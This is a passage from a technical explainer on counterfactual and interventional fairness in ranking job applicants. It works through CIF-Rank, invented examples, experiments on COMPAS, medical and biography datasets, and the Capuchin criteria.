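$$Y'_i=f_Y(x_i,g_0,r_0)+\epsilon^Y_i .$$

A moving company might defend the second version under US law by arguing that lifting is a business necessity. Yang and colleagues would put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to use a resolving variable, because using one means assuming that the world is already less unfair.

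Their definition adapts the counterfactual fairness of Kusner and colleagues, with a place in the list instead of a prediction. A ranking $\hat\tau$ is counterfactually fair if, for every place $k$, all features $x$ and every pair of different attribute values $a$ and $a'$,

$$P(\hat\tau(Y_{A\leftarrow a})=k\mid X=x,A=a)=P(\hat\tau(Y_{A\leftarrow a'})=k\mid X=x,A=a).$$

An applicant's probability of being ranked in each position must therefore stay the same if their race or gender changes. The counterfactual holds resolving mediators fixed. Yang and colleagues mention looser versions, such as equal expected positions or equality for only some values of $k$, but do not develop them. The definition does not require the ranking to be good, so a random ranking would satisfy it.

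CIF-Rank satisfies this criterion because, after the second step, an applicant's score depends only on the reference values, the applicant's error terms and any resolving mediators. A change of race or gender affects none of these, so it cannot affect the order. The proof assumes that the causal model is correct and that the data are sufficient to estimate it, which requires, among other things, that no hidden variable affects both the mediator and the score. With estimated equations, the result holds only approximately.

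### Four applicants

A small invented example shows what the two versions do. Men have $G=1$ and women $G=0$. Men have two points more skill on average, and the software adds a further point for being a man, which amounts to a one-point penalty for women:

$$\text{skill}=5+2G+e,\qquad \text{score}=\text{skill}+G .$$

The reference group is women, so the last two columns give everyone's score as a woman.

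| Applicant | Gender | $e$ | Skill | Observed score (place) | Skill resolving (place) | Skill not resolving (place) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | woman | 1.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 (3) | 6.5 (2) | 6.5 (1) |
| Ben | man | 0 | 7 | 8 (1) | 7 (1) | 5 (3) |
| Cal | man | −1 | 6 | 7 (2) | 6 (3) | 4 (4) |
| Dee | woman | 0.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 (4) | 5.2 (4) | 5.2 (2) |

If skill is treated as resolving, the method subtracts one point from each man's score, and Ana moves ahead of Cal, who is less skilled than she is. If skill is not treated as resolving, the method subtracts three points from each man's score. Dee then moves ahead of Ben, although his skill is 7 and hers is 5.2, because she is slightly above average for a woman and he is exactly average for a man.

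Whether Dee should be ahead of Ben depends on why men have more skill in this example and whether the employer should have to correct for it. Zehlike and colleagues link CIF-Rank to John Rawls's fair equality of opportunity, in which equally talented people have equal prospects of success. On that view, the error term represents talent and the two-point gap represents unequal prospects. But an employer hiring piano movers needs the skill that applicants have now.

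### Changing one applicant or the whole pool

The penalty lowers every woman's score by one point, but its effect on her place varies. If the employer removes it for Ana alone, her score rises from 6.5 to 7.5 and she moves up one place, past Cal. If the employer removes it for Dee alone, her score rises from 5.2 to 6.2 and she stays last. If Cal had not applied, Ana would not have moved either. The effect on place therefore depends on how close the neighbouring scores are, which makes places much harder to analyse than scores.

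Larger changes to one person at a time produce ranks that cannot all hold in one list. If Ana were a man, with the skill she would then have had, she would score 9.5 and rank first. If Dee were a man instead, she would score 8.2 and also rank first, ahead of Ben, who has 8. If both were men, Ana would rank first and Dee second.

The same thing happens with the eight applicants in the opening example. If only Dana were scored as a man, she would come second, with 88 points to Tom's 90. If all eight were scored as men, Anna would rise to 97 and Dana would come third. Dana gets an interview either way, but with a shorter shortlist, the choice of calculation could determine whether she gets one.

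The definition of a counterfactually fair ranking concerns a change to one applicant, since it conditions on one person's features and attributes. Comparing an all-female pool with an all-male pool would be of little use. In the four-person example, both pools would be ranked Ana, Dee, Ben, Cal, because the switch would change everyone's score by the same three points, so software that openly penalised women would pass. Comparing the pools' average places would not help either, since the average of four places is always 2.5.

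CIF-Rank satisfies this one-person definition by adjusting every applicant's score. If Dee alone had been a man, her skill would have been 7.2 and her observed score 8.2, but the version that treats skill as non-resolving would subtract three points and return her to 5.2. Everyone else's adjusted score would stay the same, so Dee would still come second. Adjusting only Dee's score, while leaving the men with their extra points, would not satisfy the definition.

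### Race and gender together

A hiring process can be fair to women overall and to Black applicants overall but unfair to Black women. Suppose White men, White women, Black men and Black women each make up a quarter of the applicants, and the employer interviews two White women and two Black men. Half the interviews go to women and half to Black applicants, but no Black woman gets one. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality" for discrimination of this kind, which arises from a combination of attributes.

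Yang and colleagues represent the combination with an interaction term. For the moving company, the equation for the score is

$$f_Y(X,G,R)=\beta_0+\beta_1X+\eta_GG+\eta_RR+\eta_{RG}RG .$$

Let $G=1$ now stand for women and $R=1$ for Black applicants. If $\eta_G=-2$, $\eta_R=-3$ and $\eta_{RG}=-4$, a White woman loses two points and a Black man loses three, but a Black woman loses nine rather than the five that the first two terms add up to. Suppose the four groups are of equal size and do not otherwise differ. An employer who omitted the last term and used the best additive fit would correct the scores of White women and Black men too generously. After the correction, Black women and White men would both average two points less than those two groups.

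A mediator can also be resolving for one attribute but not another. The moving company might accept that men lift more than women but treat any racial gap in lifting as an effect of discrimination. The method then recomputes the weight-lifting result with the reference race and the applicant's own gender, $X'_i=f_X(g_i,r_0)+\epsilon^X_i$. Merging race and gender into a single attribute with four values would make it impossible to treat the mediator differently for each.

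Interactions are difficult to estimate when the groups are small. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (Gohar and Cheng, 2023) describes this as a general problem, since smaller subgroups have sparser data and therefore greater uncertainty. One demonstration of CIF-Rank adjusts a ranking of 51 US computer science departments for size and region. The departments fall into six groups, with an average of fewer than nine in each. The adjusted ranking has more small departments in its top 20 than the original, but each group's adjustment is estimated from very few cases.

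### Does the reference group matter?

Yang and colleagues call the choice of reference group "essentially arbitrary" and suggest that future work examine how much depends on it. For the equation above, algebra answers the question. Write $\mu(g,r)$ for a group's average weight-lifting result and $\eta(g,r)$ for the sum of its race, gender and interaction terms. If weight-lifting is not resolving, the counterfactual score is

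$$Y'_i=\left[\beta_0+\beta_1\,\mu(g_0,r_0)+\eta(g_0,r_0)\right]+\beta_1\epsilon^X_i+\epsilon^Y_i .$$

The reference group appears only inside the brackets, which have the same value for every applicant. Choosing another group changes all the scores by the same amount, so the order stays the same. If the four applicants above are scored as men, Ana gets 9.5, Dee 8.2, Ben 8 and Cal 7, which is the same order as before. The same argument works when weight-lifting is resolving, with $\beta_1x_i$ in place of the terms for the average and the error.

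Rus, Yates and de Rijke (2026), in *Judiciously Reducing Sub-group Comparisons for Learning Intersectional Fair Representations*, note that critics object to using the advantaged group as the reference because doing so treats that group as the norm. In an additive model, however, scoring everyone as a White man produces the same ranking as scoring everyone as a Black woman, so the objection can concern only how the employer describes the method.

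The choice of reference group matters when a mediator's slope differs between groups. Suppose software gives men five points per year of experience and women four, and experience is a resolving variable. One applicant has two more years of experience than a rival, but the rival is nine points ahead on everything else. Scoring everyone as a man makes the two years worth ten points, so the more experienced applicant wins by one. Scoring everyone as a woman makes the two years worth eight, so the rival wins by one. Averaging each applicant's two scores, another option that Yang and colleagues mention, produces a tie. All three rankings satisfy the definition, so somebody has to choose between them on other grounds.

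Another exception occurs when a mediator is resolving for gender but not for race. If the gender gap in weight-lifting is larger among Black applicants than among White applicants, the choice of reference race determines which of the two gaps remains in everyone's scores.

### When the groups end up with equal scores

When no mediator is resolving, the formula for $Y'_i$ contains only the constant in brackets and error terms. If the error terms are independent of race and gender, as the causal model assumes, every group has the same distribution of counterfactual scores, so any top-k satisfies demographic parity on average. In a small pool, chance can still produce an uneven list, as it does for the four applicants, where the two women happen to have the larger error terms.

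In this additive case, the method gives every member of a group the same adjustment, equal to the total effect of moving from that group to the reference group. *A Study of Pre-processing Fairness Intervention Methods for Ranking People* (Rus, Yates and de Rijke, 2024) describes CIF-Rank this way when applying it to recruitment data. If the equations are fitted by least squares with a separate term for each group, the total effect is the difference between the groups' average scores. The employer could then get the same order by subtracting each group's average from its members' scores, without knowing anyone's weight-lifting result. The causal graph is needed only to justify the subtraction, because it rules out other causes of the gap.

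Equal averages don't guarantee equal shares at the top of the ranking. Least squares makes the leftover errors average zero in every group, even if they aren't independent of group. If one group's errors are more spread out, that group will still have more people at both ends of the list. So the employer gets parity throughout the ranking only if the errors have the same distribution in every group. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) and *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity* (2024) disagree about whether the resemblance between the two criteria extends beyond such models.

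The method does not necessarily produce parity when a mediator is resolving, because it removes only the score gap between people with equal values of that mediator. If weight-lifting is the resolving mediator, for example, groups that differ in it will still differ in their scores.

### The moving-company experiment

Yang and colleagues tested the method on invented data for 2,000 applicants to the moving company and averaged the results over 100 runs. Women and Black applicants each make up 37% of the pool, and race is independent of gender. Being a man adds 1 to the weight-lifting score and 0.12 directly to the qualification score. Being White adds 0.08 directly to the qualification score and nothing to the weight-lifting score. Each point of weight-lifting adds 0.8 to the qualification score. These weights include no interaction between race and gender, so the experiment does not test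 the method on the kind of disadvantage that the interaction term represents.

The researchers measured each group's selection rate, which is its share of the top k divided by its share of the applicants. A rate of 1 indicates parity. The rates below are calculated from the shares they report for the original ranking at the top 50, 100 and 200.

| Group | Share of applicants | Share of original top-k | Selection rate |
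|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 40% | 62–64% | about 1.6 |
| Black men | 23% | 27–28% | about 1.2 |
| White women | 23% | 6% | about 0.3 |
| Black women | 14% | 3–9% | 0.2–0.6 |

They then applied CIF-Rank with weight-lifting as a resolving variable. The method does not remove the gap in weight-lifting, so women should still have lower selection rates than men, as they do in the reported results. Black and White men should have equal rates, because race affects the score only directly in these data and the method removes the direct effect. However, the reported rate is 1.5 for Black men and just over 1 for White men.

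Yang and colleagues reported the same figures in 2020 and repeated them in the published paper without explaining them. Chance is an unlikely cause after 100 runs. Adding back about twice the true race penalty would produce a reversal of roughly this size, but this explanation is only a guess.

Another result is inconsistent with the equations. Since everyone in the same race and gender group receives the same adjustment, nobody should overtake another member of their own group. The researchers check this by dividing the lowest score among a group's selected members by the highest score among those left out, with 1 as the best possible value. On the moving-company data the ratio lies between 0.89 and 0.98, which they interpret as limited reordering, but under the equations there should be none. The software used for the experiment may therefore have differed slightly from the published procedure,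 so the selection rates are weak evidence about how the procedure itself behaves.

For comparison, Yang and colleagues also ranked Black and White applicants separately by their original scores and filled the top-k in proportion to the two groups' sizes. This quota guarantees racial parity but leaves the direct penalty of 0.12 for women in place. CIF-Rank is meant to remove that penalty even when weight-lifting is treated as resolving.

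Both methods lose little utility, which the paper measures as the percentage fall in the selected applicants' total original score. The loss is at most 1% for CIF-Rank and close to zero for the quota. But this measure treats the original scores as correct, including the penalties that CIF-Rank is meant to remove. If the employer in the four-person example interviews two people, replacing Cal with Ana lowers the total score from 15 to 14.5, a loss of 3.3%, but raises total skill from 13 to 13.5. Like the ratio that Wu and colleagues use, the measure also depends on where the scale starts. Adding ten points to everyone's score would reduce the loss to 1.4% without changing who gets an interview.

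A variant with 10,000 applicants adds age, which has almost no effect below 45, a slightly negative effect from 45 to 55 and a stronger negative effect above 55. The average age is 45 for Black applicants and 35 for White applicants. The racial quota narrows the gap between Black and White applicants, but selection rates still drop sharply at around age 50 in every group. Under CIF-Rank, which here scores everyone as if they were the same age, race and gender, age makes no material difference to selection. The loss is again at most 1%. The causal model can use age as a number, whereas a quota on age would require dividing applicants into age bands.

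### Criminal defendants and medical patients

The paper's real data come from COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending. Yang and colleagues used 4,162 Black and White defendants with at least one prior arrest and ranked them from lowest to highest risk score, as if to prioritise them for release or support. The number of prior arrests is the mediator. The original shares are for the top 500, 1,000 and 1,500 defendants.

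| Group | Share of defendants | Share of original top-k | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 25% | 33–38% | 1.3–1.5 |
| Black men | 59% | 46–49% | about 0.8 |
| White women | 6% | 7–8% | 1.2–1.3 |
| Black women | 10% | 8–10% | 0.8–1.0 |

Treating prior arrests as resolving raises the selection rates for Black men and women and lowers the rate for White men so much that none remain in the top 500. The utility loss is between 3% and 8%. If prior arrests are instead treated as non-resolving, on the grounds that arrests themselves reflect racial discrimination, the loss is between 3% and 10%. Selection rates at the larger values of $k$ are then close to 1 for all four groups, as expected from the derivation, but the top 500 contains only Black defendants.

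The published paper reports this departure from parity, as the 2020 results did, but does not explain it. The scoring scale is a plausible reason. COMPAS scores are whole numbers from 1 to 10, and many defendants in every group score low. The method shifts each group's scores by a constant, moving groups with higher average risk down relative to the others. A Black defendant who started at 1 can therefore end up below every White defendant, since no White defendant started below 1. The shift makes the group averages match, but not the lowest parts of the distributions. A company that scores applicants from 1 to 10 could get the same result at the top of its list, where many good applicants share the maximum score.

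Zehlike and colleagues list MEPS, a US survey of medical expenditure, among the method's test datasets, but the published paper does not include it. In a 2020 test on that dataset, Yang and colleagues ranked 15,675 people from highest to lowest use of health care. White women originally had the highest selection rate and Black women the lowest. The adjusted ranking brought the groups' rates closer together and substantially raised the rate for Black women.

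The utility loss on MEPS was much larger, between 13.6% and 18.8% for the top 50 to 200. Scores there run from 0 to 500 and fall steeply after the first 20 people, so replacing a few of those 20 removes a large part of the total. The model also allows health-care use to vary with age differently in each race and gender group, so the choice of reference group can change the order, and the method can also reorder people within a group. The average age of White men in the top 50 rose from 57 to 70, while that of Black women fell from 67 to 61.

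### Training a ranker on counterfactual scores

CIF-Rank can also prepare training data for a learned ranker. The employer fits the causal model to past applicants, replaces their scores and any non-resolving mediators with counterfactual values, and trains the ranker on the result. The employer can then rank new applicants with or without first adjusting their data using the same causal model, but the proof of fairness applies only if the data are adjusted.

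The four applicants show what can go wrong otherwise. If skill is not resolving, the adjusted training data contain skills of 6.5, 5, 4 and 5.2, and each score equals the skill. A model trained on enough such data would learn to rank by skill. If it then receives four new applicants with the original, unadjusted skills of 6.5, 7, 6 and 5.2, it will rank them Ben, Ana, Cal, Dee, the same order as when skill is resolving. Training has removed the one-point penalty, but the new data still contain the two-point gap in skill. An employer who considers skill resolving would get the intended order without adjusting the new data.

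Yang and colleagues tested both options on the moving-company data with ListNet, a common method that learns from whole ordered lists, using 50 pairs of training and test sets. They measured average precision, which reaches 100% only when the model's top-k contains the same people as the target list in the same order. A model trained and tested on the original data scored 77%.

| Weight-lifting in the training data | New applicants not adjusted | New applicants adjusted |
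|---|---|---|
| Resolving | 68% | 83% |
| Not resolving | 27% | 91% |

The two columns probably use different targets, so the fall in average precision from 91% when the new applicants are adjusted to 27% when they aren't can't be read simply as the effect of leaving out the adjustment. The paper defines the target as the order of the original scores. Women hold at most 15% of the places in the original top-k but would hold 37% under parity, so a top-k with parity could share at most 78% of its members with the original one. Average precision cannot exceed that share, so a result of 91% is possible only if the target was the adjusted order.

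The researchers also measured sensitivity, the percentage of people who belong in the top 200 that the model places there. The model trained on the original data reached 90% for White men and for Black men, 95% for White women and 100% for Black women. Training on adjusted data and adjusting the new applicants' data gave broadly similar results for every group. Leaving the new applicants' data unadjusted lowered sensitivity for women.

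Adjusting new applicants requires knowing each one's race and gender when ranking them. Rus and colleagues note that European data-protection law generally forbids processing special categories of sensitive information, though it treats gender and age as exceptions. An employer there might lawfully obtain suitable training data but still have to rank real applicants without the adjustment that the proof depends on.

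## Counterfactual ranking across many occupations

CIF-Rank, the previous section's method, corrects one list at a time. But a recruitment company ranks applicants for many kinds of job, and its software may favour men for some and women for others. In *Counterfactual Representations for Intersectional Fair Ranking in Recruitment*, Rus, de Rijke and Yates (2023) tested how well counterfactual scores work when the bias differs between jobs.

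### Twenty-eight lists of biographies

Rus and colleagues drew their applicants from a public dataset of 397,340 online biographies that De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected for *Bias in Bios*. The dataset covers 28 occupations, from professor (118,400 biographies) to rapper (1,406), and records each person's gender based on the pronouns in the text. Rus and colleagues treated the people in each occupation as applicants for a job in it. They used a software package to infer nationality from names, reasoning that a recruiter might also infer it that way. They dropped Americans because the package could not identify them reliably. That left four groups: European women, European men, non-European women and non-European men, where "non-European" means from Africa, Asia or Latin America.

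No recruiter had graded these people, so the researchers scored each applicant by the similarity between the biography and the job title. They measured similarity with word2vec, a word embedding, which represents words as lists of numbers so that words from similar contexts get similar numbers. Word2vec tends to reproduce gender stereotypes, and the researchers wanted it to simulate existing bias. The mediators in their causal model are the number of times the biography names the occupation and two measures of the biography's length. Non-European women are the reference group.

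They computed the counterfactual scores in three ways: with one causal model for all the data, with a separate model for each occupation, and with one model whose graph includes occupation as a cause of the features and the score. They measured each group's share of the top ten, averaged over five random test samples.

### One correction for every job

The single model mostly helped European men, who were not the people it was meant to help. It raised their share of the top ten in 22 of the 28 occupations and lowered it in none. Among surgeons, their share rose from 30% to 40%, while the share of non-European women fell from 6% to zero.

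A single correction across occupations can widen the gap between men and women in some of them. Suppose the software scores men six points above equally suitable women among surgeons and eight points below them among nurses, with equal numbers of surgeons and nurses. Men are one point behind on average, so a single model gives every man an extra point. Male surgeons' lead then grows to seven points, and male nurses are still seven points behind. Separate models for each occupation would subtract six points from male surgeons and add eight to male nurses.

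Pooling also mixes in differences between occupations that don't affect any ranking. If nurses' biographies resemble their job title more closely than surgeons' do, women will seem to have an advantage, although no nurse competes with a surgeon. Rus and colleagues similarly explain that European men scored lower in the pooled data because many of them had low scores in occupations where non-European women filled more of the top places. The estimated effects were also very small, so many lists barely changed.

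The table gives women's share of the top ten, adding the two female groups together.

| Occupation | Original | One model for all | One model per occupation | Occupation in the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietitian | 100% | 98% | 94% | 94% |
| Paralegal | 88% | 88% | 74% | 72% |
| Teacher | 68% | 64% | 44% | 46% |
| Filmmaker | 28% | 26% | 16% | 18% |
| Rapper | 24% | 24% | 16% | 18% |
| Surgeon | 10% | 4% | 12% | 10% |
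| Accountant | 10% | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| Comedian | 8% | 6% | 20% | 22% |
| Software engineer | 4% | 4% | 12% | 12% |

Separate models brought women into the top ten for comedians and software engineers, and men into the top ten for paralegals. They also narrowed the gap between nationalities among male dentists, where the share of European men rose from 6% to 26% and the share of non-European men fell from 52% to 36%.

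Some lists got worse. The share of women fell among filmmakers, rappers and accountants, where it was already low. Among teachers, European men's share of the places rose from 28% to 46%. Rus and colleagues also mention the accountants and attribute the gain there to non-European men, but their own figures show European men rising from 48% to 54%.

The published shares imply that, on average across all 28 occupations, 3.3 of the ten places in the original lists would have to go to a different group for each group to hold a quarter of them. The average is 3.4 with the single model and 3.0 with either of the other two. Separate models brought a widespread but small improvement, moving 20 occupations closer to equal shares and four further away.

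Adding occupation to the graph works about as well as fitting separate models, provided the equation for the score lets the effect of gender vary with occupation. This requires an interaction term like the one Yang and colleagues used for race and gender. An equation that only added a constant for each occupation would be consistent with the same graph, but it would give every occupation the same gender correction.

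Bias also changes direction across occupations in systems other than word2vec. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise occupations from the same biographies. One correctly identified 71% of male surgeons but only 54.5% of female surgeons, and across occupations the gap tended to favour whichever gender was more common. Human employers show a similar pattern. *Getting a Foot in the Door* (Park and Oh, 2025) combined 37 US experiments with fictitious applications and found no significant gender gap overall, but an occupation's gender composition predicted the bias. *Gender Composition Predicts Gender Bias* (Galos and Coppock, 2023) reached the same conclusion from experiments in more than 26 countries.

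### Training with protected attributes, ranking without them

Rus and colleagues propose correcting only the training data and ranking new applicants on their original features, to avoid using the new applicants' gender and nationality. The proof of fairness then no longer applies. In the first version of *Causal intersectionality for fair ranking*, Yang, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2020) warn that counterfactual fairness may fail or hold only approximately under this approach.

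Rus and colleagues used RankNet, a ranker that learns from pairs of candidates. They report that training on corrected data gave at least one group a welcome increase in 11 occupations, even when the new applicants' data were left uncorrected. For dietitians, men's share of the top ten rose from 10% to 18%. But shares became less equal for poets, where women's fell from 14% to 8%, and for teachers, where women's rose from 66% to 74%. Measured by the number of places that would have to go to a different group to make shares equal, nine occupations improved, ten got worse and nine stayed the same. The average was 3.3 places both before and after. It fell to 3.0 only when the new applicants' data were also corrected, which requires information that the method is supposed to do without.

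The researchers measured ranking quality by normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which compares the top ten with the best possible top ten and gives higher places more weight. On the original data, RankNet scored 48% and ListNet, the ranker Yang and colleagues had used, scored 35%. Training RankNet on corrected data did not lower its score, and correcting the test applicants' data as well raised it to 57%. The target presumably changed along with the data, so the rise probably means that the corrected order is easier to predict from these features.

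Later tests by the same group were no more encouraging. In 2024, Rus and colleagues looked at gender alone and again ranked applicants using uncorrected data. The under-represented gender gained in 13 of the 28 occupations, but the lists became less balanced in eight. On average, the protected group's share of the top ten rose from 20% to 22%, and NDCG rose from 0.86 to 0.93. FA\*IR, which reserves places and so requires data on each applicant's gender, reached 33% with an NDCG of 0.98.

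The 2024 study also used profiles from XING, a professional networking site, with 40 people for each job title. Only about 24 of the 40 were used for training, and in some occupations the estimated bias was opposite to the bias in the test data. For lawyers, the correction raised the scores of men, who were already over-represented. Rus and colleagues retested CIF-Rank in 2026 on 27 of the biography occupations and found that it changed neither the most disadvantaged group's share of the top ten (11%) nor the NDCG (0.71).

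### What the top ten can reveal

A group's share of the top ten is a parity measure, not a causal one. The 2023 version is also unusual because it aims to give each group a quarter of the places, regardless of the group's share of applicants. In the test portion of the full dataset, 14.6% of surgeons are women. As the previous section showed, a perfect correction with no resolving variables would give women about that share of the top places, yet they would still count as badly under-represented on this measure. With separate models, women's share of the top places for surgeons was 12%. That may be close to a full correction, although dropping Americans could have changed the share of women in the pool.

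The shares are also coarse. Five lists of ten contain 50 places, so replacing one person in one list can change a share by two percentage points. Many of the reported changes are no larger than that.

The scores are a more basic problem. They measure how closely a biography's wording resembles a job title, so a high NDCG on the original data means that the ranker has reproduced a score chosen for its stereotypes. Nobody knows how much of a gender gap in these scores comes from the embedding and how much from what people wrote. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that men and women in the same occupation may specialise in different things or describe themselves differently. Swapping the gendered words in the biographies changed between 4.6% and 12.2% of their classifiers' predictions, but they caution that this does not show what a classifier would predict if the person were of the other gender,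 since everything correlated with gender would have to change too. CIF-Rank is designed to estimate this harder counterfactual, but here it has only three crude measures of the text.

Rus and colleagues acknowledge that the data do not come from real recruitment and lack detail on education and work experience. Word2vec's stereotypes may also differ from the biases of current software. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), ten of thirteen language models slightly favoured women, and one favoured men.

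### Synthetic applicants with a known gender effect

Simulated data avoid the problem of unknown causes. In *Causal Synthetic Data Generation in Recruitment*, Iommi, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025) generated job offers and CVs from two causal graphs, which they drew up after interviewing human-resources staff four times at three Italian companies. In the CV graph, age affects experience, while education, experience and job sector affect skills. Gender directly affects only whether the person wants full-time or part-time work. They estimated the graphs' equations from 10,000 real job offers from a Spanish recruitment company and 1,020 CVs assembled from donated ones.

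A parameter $\alpha$ controls the gender effect. The printed formulas are inconsistent, but the reported percentages fit a simple rule, which multiplies a group's odds of wanting part-time work by $e^\alpha$:

$$\frac{P'(\text{part-time})}{P'(\text{full-time})}=e^{\alpha}\,\frac{P(\text{part-time})}{P(\text{full-time})}.$$

With $\alpha=0$, 24% of men want part-time work, compared with 59% of women and non-binary applicants. Setting $\alpha=-1.5$ for the second group lowers the 59% to 25%, which nearly removes the difference.

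Iommi and colleagues then ranked the applicants with a scoring rule of their own:

$$s = 0.8\,\text{education}+0.5\,\text{experience}+1.0\,\text{skills}+w\,\text{hours}+\text{noise}.$$

Each term measures, from 0 to 1, how well the applicant matches the job offer. The weight $w$ is 0, 0.5, 0.8 or 1. Each of ten runs had 300 job offers and 1,000 applicants, half of them men, and every applicant competed for every job.

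When the weight $w$ was 0, gender could not affect the score, and the groups had equal chances of reaching the top places for every value of $\alpha$. When $w$ was positive, women and non-binary applicants lost places as more of them wanted part-time work, because 86.6% of the jobs were full-time. When the researchers made men the group that mostly wanted part-time work, men lost places instead. The groups also had equal chances when they all had the same preferences.

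These results follow almost directly from the design, but because the equations are known, the effect can be calculated exactly, which is not possible with the biographies. With $\alpha=0$ and $w=1$, women and non-binary applicants score 0.35 points lower than men on average for a full-time job, since 41% of them want one, compared with 76% of men. For a part-time job, they score 0.35 points higher. Averaged over all the job offers, their disadvantage is 0.26. An employer who added 0.26 to these applicants' scores for every job would leave them with a disadvantage of 0.09 in full-time jobs and increase their advantage in part-time jobs to 0.61. Using one causal model for 28 occupations makes the same error.

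The calculation treats working hours as a non-resolving variable, so any effect of gender through hours counts as unfair. If an employer may legitimately prefer people who want the hours on offer, there is nothing to correct, because the generator contains no direct effect of gender. Iommi and colleagues measured fairness only by parity, which cannot distinguish these two cases. But anyone with the generator can compute both effects, or switch one applicant's gender while keeping the same random draws and see where that applicant would have ranked. This check is impossible with the biographies, and *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) had to leave out one method on them because that method needs a background variable that nobody observed.

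The ground truth from a data generator is valid only for the causal graph it uses. In this generator's graph, gender does not affect education or experience, so a career break to raise children, for instance, cannot disadvantage anyone. The researchers assumed, but did not test, that the graphs match real recruitment. They also used a language model to fill in some of the data, including working hours that job advertisements did not mention.

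Iommi and colleagues did not train a ranker or test a correction. Rus and colleagues did both in 2026, with simpler simulated applicants. Each applicant had two features, which could stand for years of education and experience, and a known bias that increased with each disadvantaged group the applicant belonged to. CIF-Rank brought only slight improvements in most settings, although a uniform bias should be the easiest for it to estimate and subtract. If the new applicants went uncorrected, as in the 2024 experiment, that could explain the result.

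## Interventional fairness: repairing the training data

An employer can see the score Dana got as a woman but can never see the counterfactual score she would have got as a man, so an error in the causal model may go unnoticed. In *Capuchin*, Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) propose criteria that depend only on how interventions affect whole populations. Their system, also called Capuchin, edits training data so that classifiers trained on it will meet one of these criteria.

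Their opening example is a hiring tool that a team at Amazon began training in 2014 on ten years of recruiting data to score applicants from one to five. By 2015, the team had realised that the tool favoured men. They edited it to ignore gender but could not guarantee that it would not discriminate in some other way. For example, a hobby such as captaining a women's chess team still reveals an applicant's gender. Amazon abandoned the project in 2017.

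### What population data can check

Imagine two employers who toss a coin for each applicant. The first hires anyone whose coin lands heads. The second hires women on heads and men on tails. Gender makes no difference to anyone at the first employer, but at the second, every applicant would have had the opposite result if their gender had been different. Yet an experiment that assigned gender at random would find that both employers hire half of the men and half of the women.

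The second employer is adapted from an example by Salimi and colleagues. If nobody records the coin tosses, no population experiment can tell the two employers apart. The formula for counterfactual fairness can't either, because it compares probabilities given the recorded features. Salimi and colleagues report that Kusner's team confirmed this. *Causal Fair Machine Learning via Rank-Preserving Interventional Distributions* (2023) likewise holds that individual causal effects can never be identified, so it uses an approximation that replaces each woman's value with the value at the same quantile of the men's distribution. For example, a woman at the 80th percentile among women gets the value at the 80th percentile among men.

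Population averages are easier to check, even without an experiment, if ordinary records include every common cause of the variables involved. Salimi and colleagues therefore argue that a criterion should use only interventions, written $do(A=a)$ as before.

### Fixing the department

Intervening on gender alone isn't enough in the Berkeley admissions example, because it would not separate the effect of gender through the choice of department from any other effect. Salimi and colleagues extend this example with an imaginary admissions office that hides gender but considers hobbies. Gender $A$ affects hobbies $H$ and the choice of department $D$. Hobbies also affect the choice of department, since chess players may prefer mathematics. The decision $\hat Y$ depends on hobbies and department.

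Fixing the department for everyone removes the arrows into $D$. Any remaining effect of gender must go from hobbies straight to the decision:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid do(A=a),do(D=d))=\sum_h P(\hat Y=1\mid h,d)\,P(h\mid a).$$

In a hypothetical college, two departments admit applicants based on their hobbies, which correspond exactly to gender. The first department admits 80% of its male applicants and 20% of its female applicants, while the second admits 20% of men and 80% of women. Four in five applicants of each gender apply to the department with the lower admission rate for their gender, so the overall admission rate is 32% for both men and women. Changing every applicant's gender would leave the overall rate at 32%. But if the department is held fixed, the admission rates for men and women differ by 60 percentage points.

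However, comparing men's and women's admission rates within each department can be misleading. In a second invented college, half of each gender is qualified, and both departments admit exactly the qualified applicants. The first department admits 100% of its men and 80% of its women; the second admits 44.4% and 20%. Women do worse in both departments, although neither considers gender or hobbies. These percentages imply that only a tenth of the men chose the first department, all of them qualified, while women split evenly between the two. If an experimenter assigned applicants to departments, each department would admit half of the men and half of the women.

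### From proxy fairness to justifiable fairness

Kilbertus and colleagues' criterion, which Salimi and colleagues call proxy fairness, requires that interventions on a set of proxies leave the rate of favourable decisions unchanged. The set can include the protected attribute itself. A system is fair given a fixed set of other variables $F$ if, for every value $f$ and every outcome $y$,

$$P(\hat Y=y\mid do(A=0),do(F=f))=P(\hat Y=y\mid do(A=1),do(F=f)).$$

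Interventional fairness requires this for every possible set $F$, from the empty set to all variables other than the attribute and the decision. As Salimi, Howe and Suciu (2019), in *Data Management for Causal Algorithmic Fairness*, note, this is too strict for Berkeley, where gender affected admission through the choice of department. Justifiable fairness is more permissive. The user lists the resolving variables $R$, which the researchers call admissible, and the equation must hold for every $F$ that contains all of $R$:

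$$P(\hat Y=y\mid do(A=0),do(F=f))=P(\hat Y=y\mid do(A=1),do(F=f))\quad\text{for all }F\supseteq R.$$

Interventional fairness implies justifiable fairness, which implies fairness with only $R$ fixed. Interventional fairness also implies proxy fairness when gender is the only proxy. But proxy fairness and justifiable fairness do not imply each other.

Another example shows how the weaker criteria differ. Applicants to a school choose at random between two departments, and half of them are qualified. One department admits only the qualified men who apply to it, and the other only the qualified women. Overall, the school admits a quarter of each gender. If qualifications are the resolving variable, fixing them shows no gender difference, since half of the qualified men and half of the qualified women get in. Fixing the department as well shows that one department admits every qualified man and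 no women.

| Case | Resolving variable | Proxy fairness (on gender) | Fair with only $R$ fixed | Justifiable | Interventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender affects admission only through department | Department | no | yes | yes | no |
| First college, which admits by hobby | Department | yes | no | no | no |
| School with a men's and a women's department | Qualifications | yes | yes | no | no |
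| Second employer, coin unrecorded | None | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Counterfactual fairness does not fit into this order. In the opening example, a ten-point bonus for women made the scores counterfactually fair. That bonus violates both justifiable and interventional fairness, because with experience fixed at any value, a woman scores ten points more than a man.

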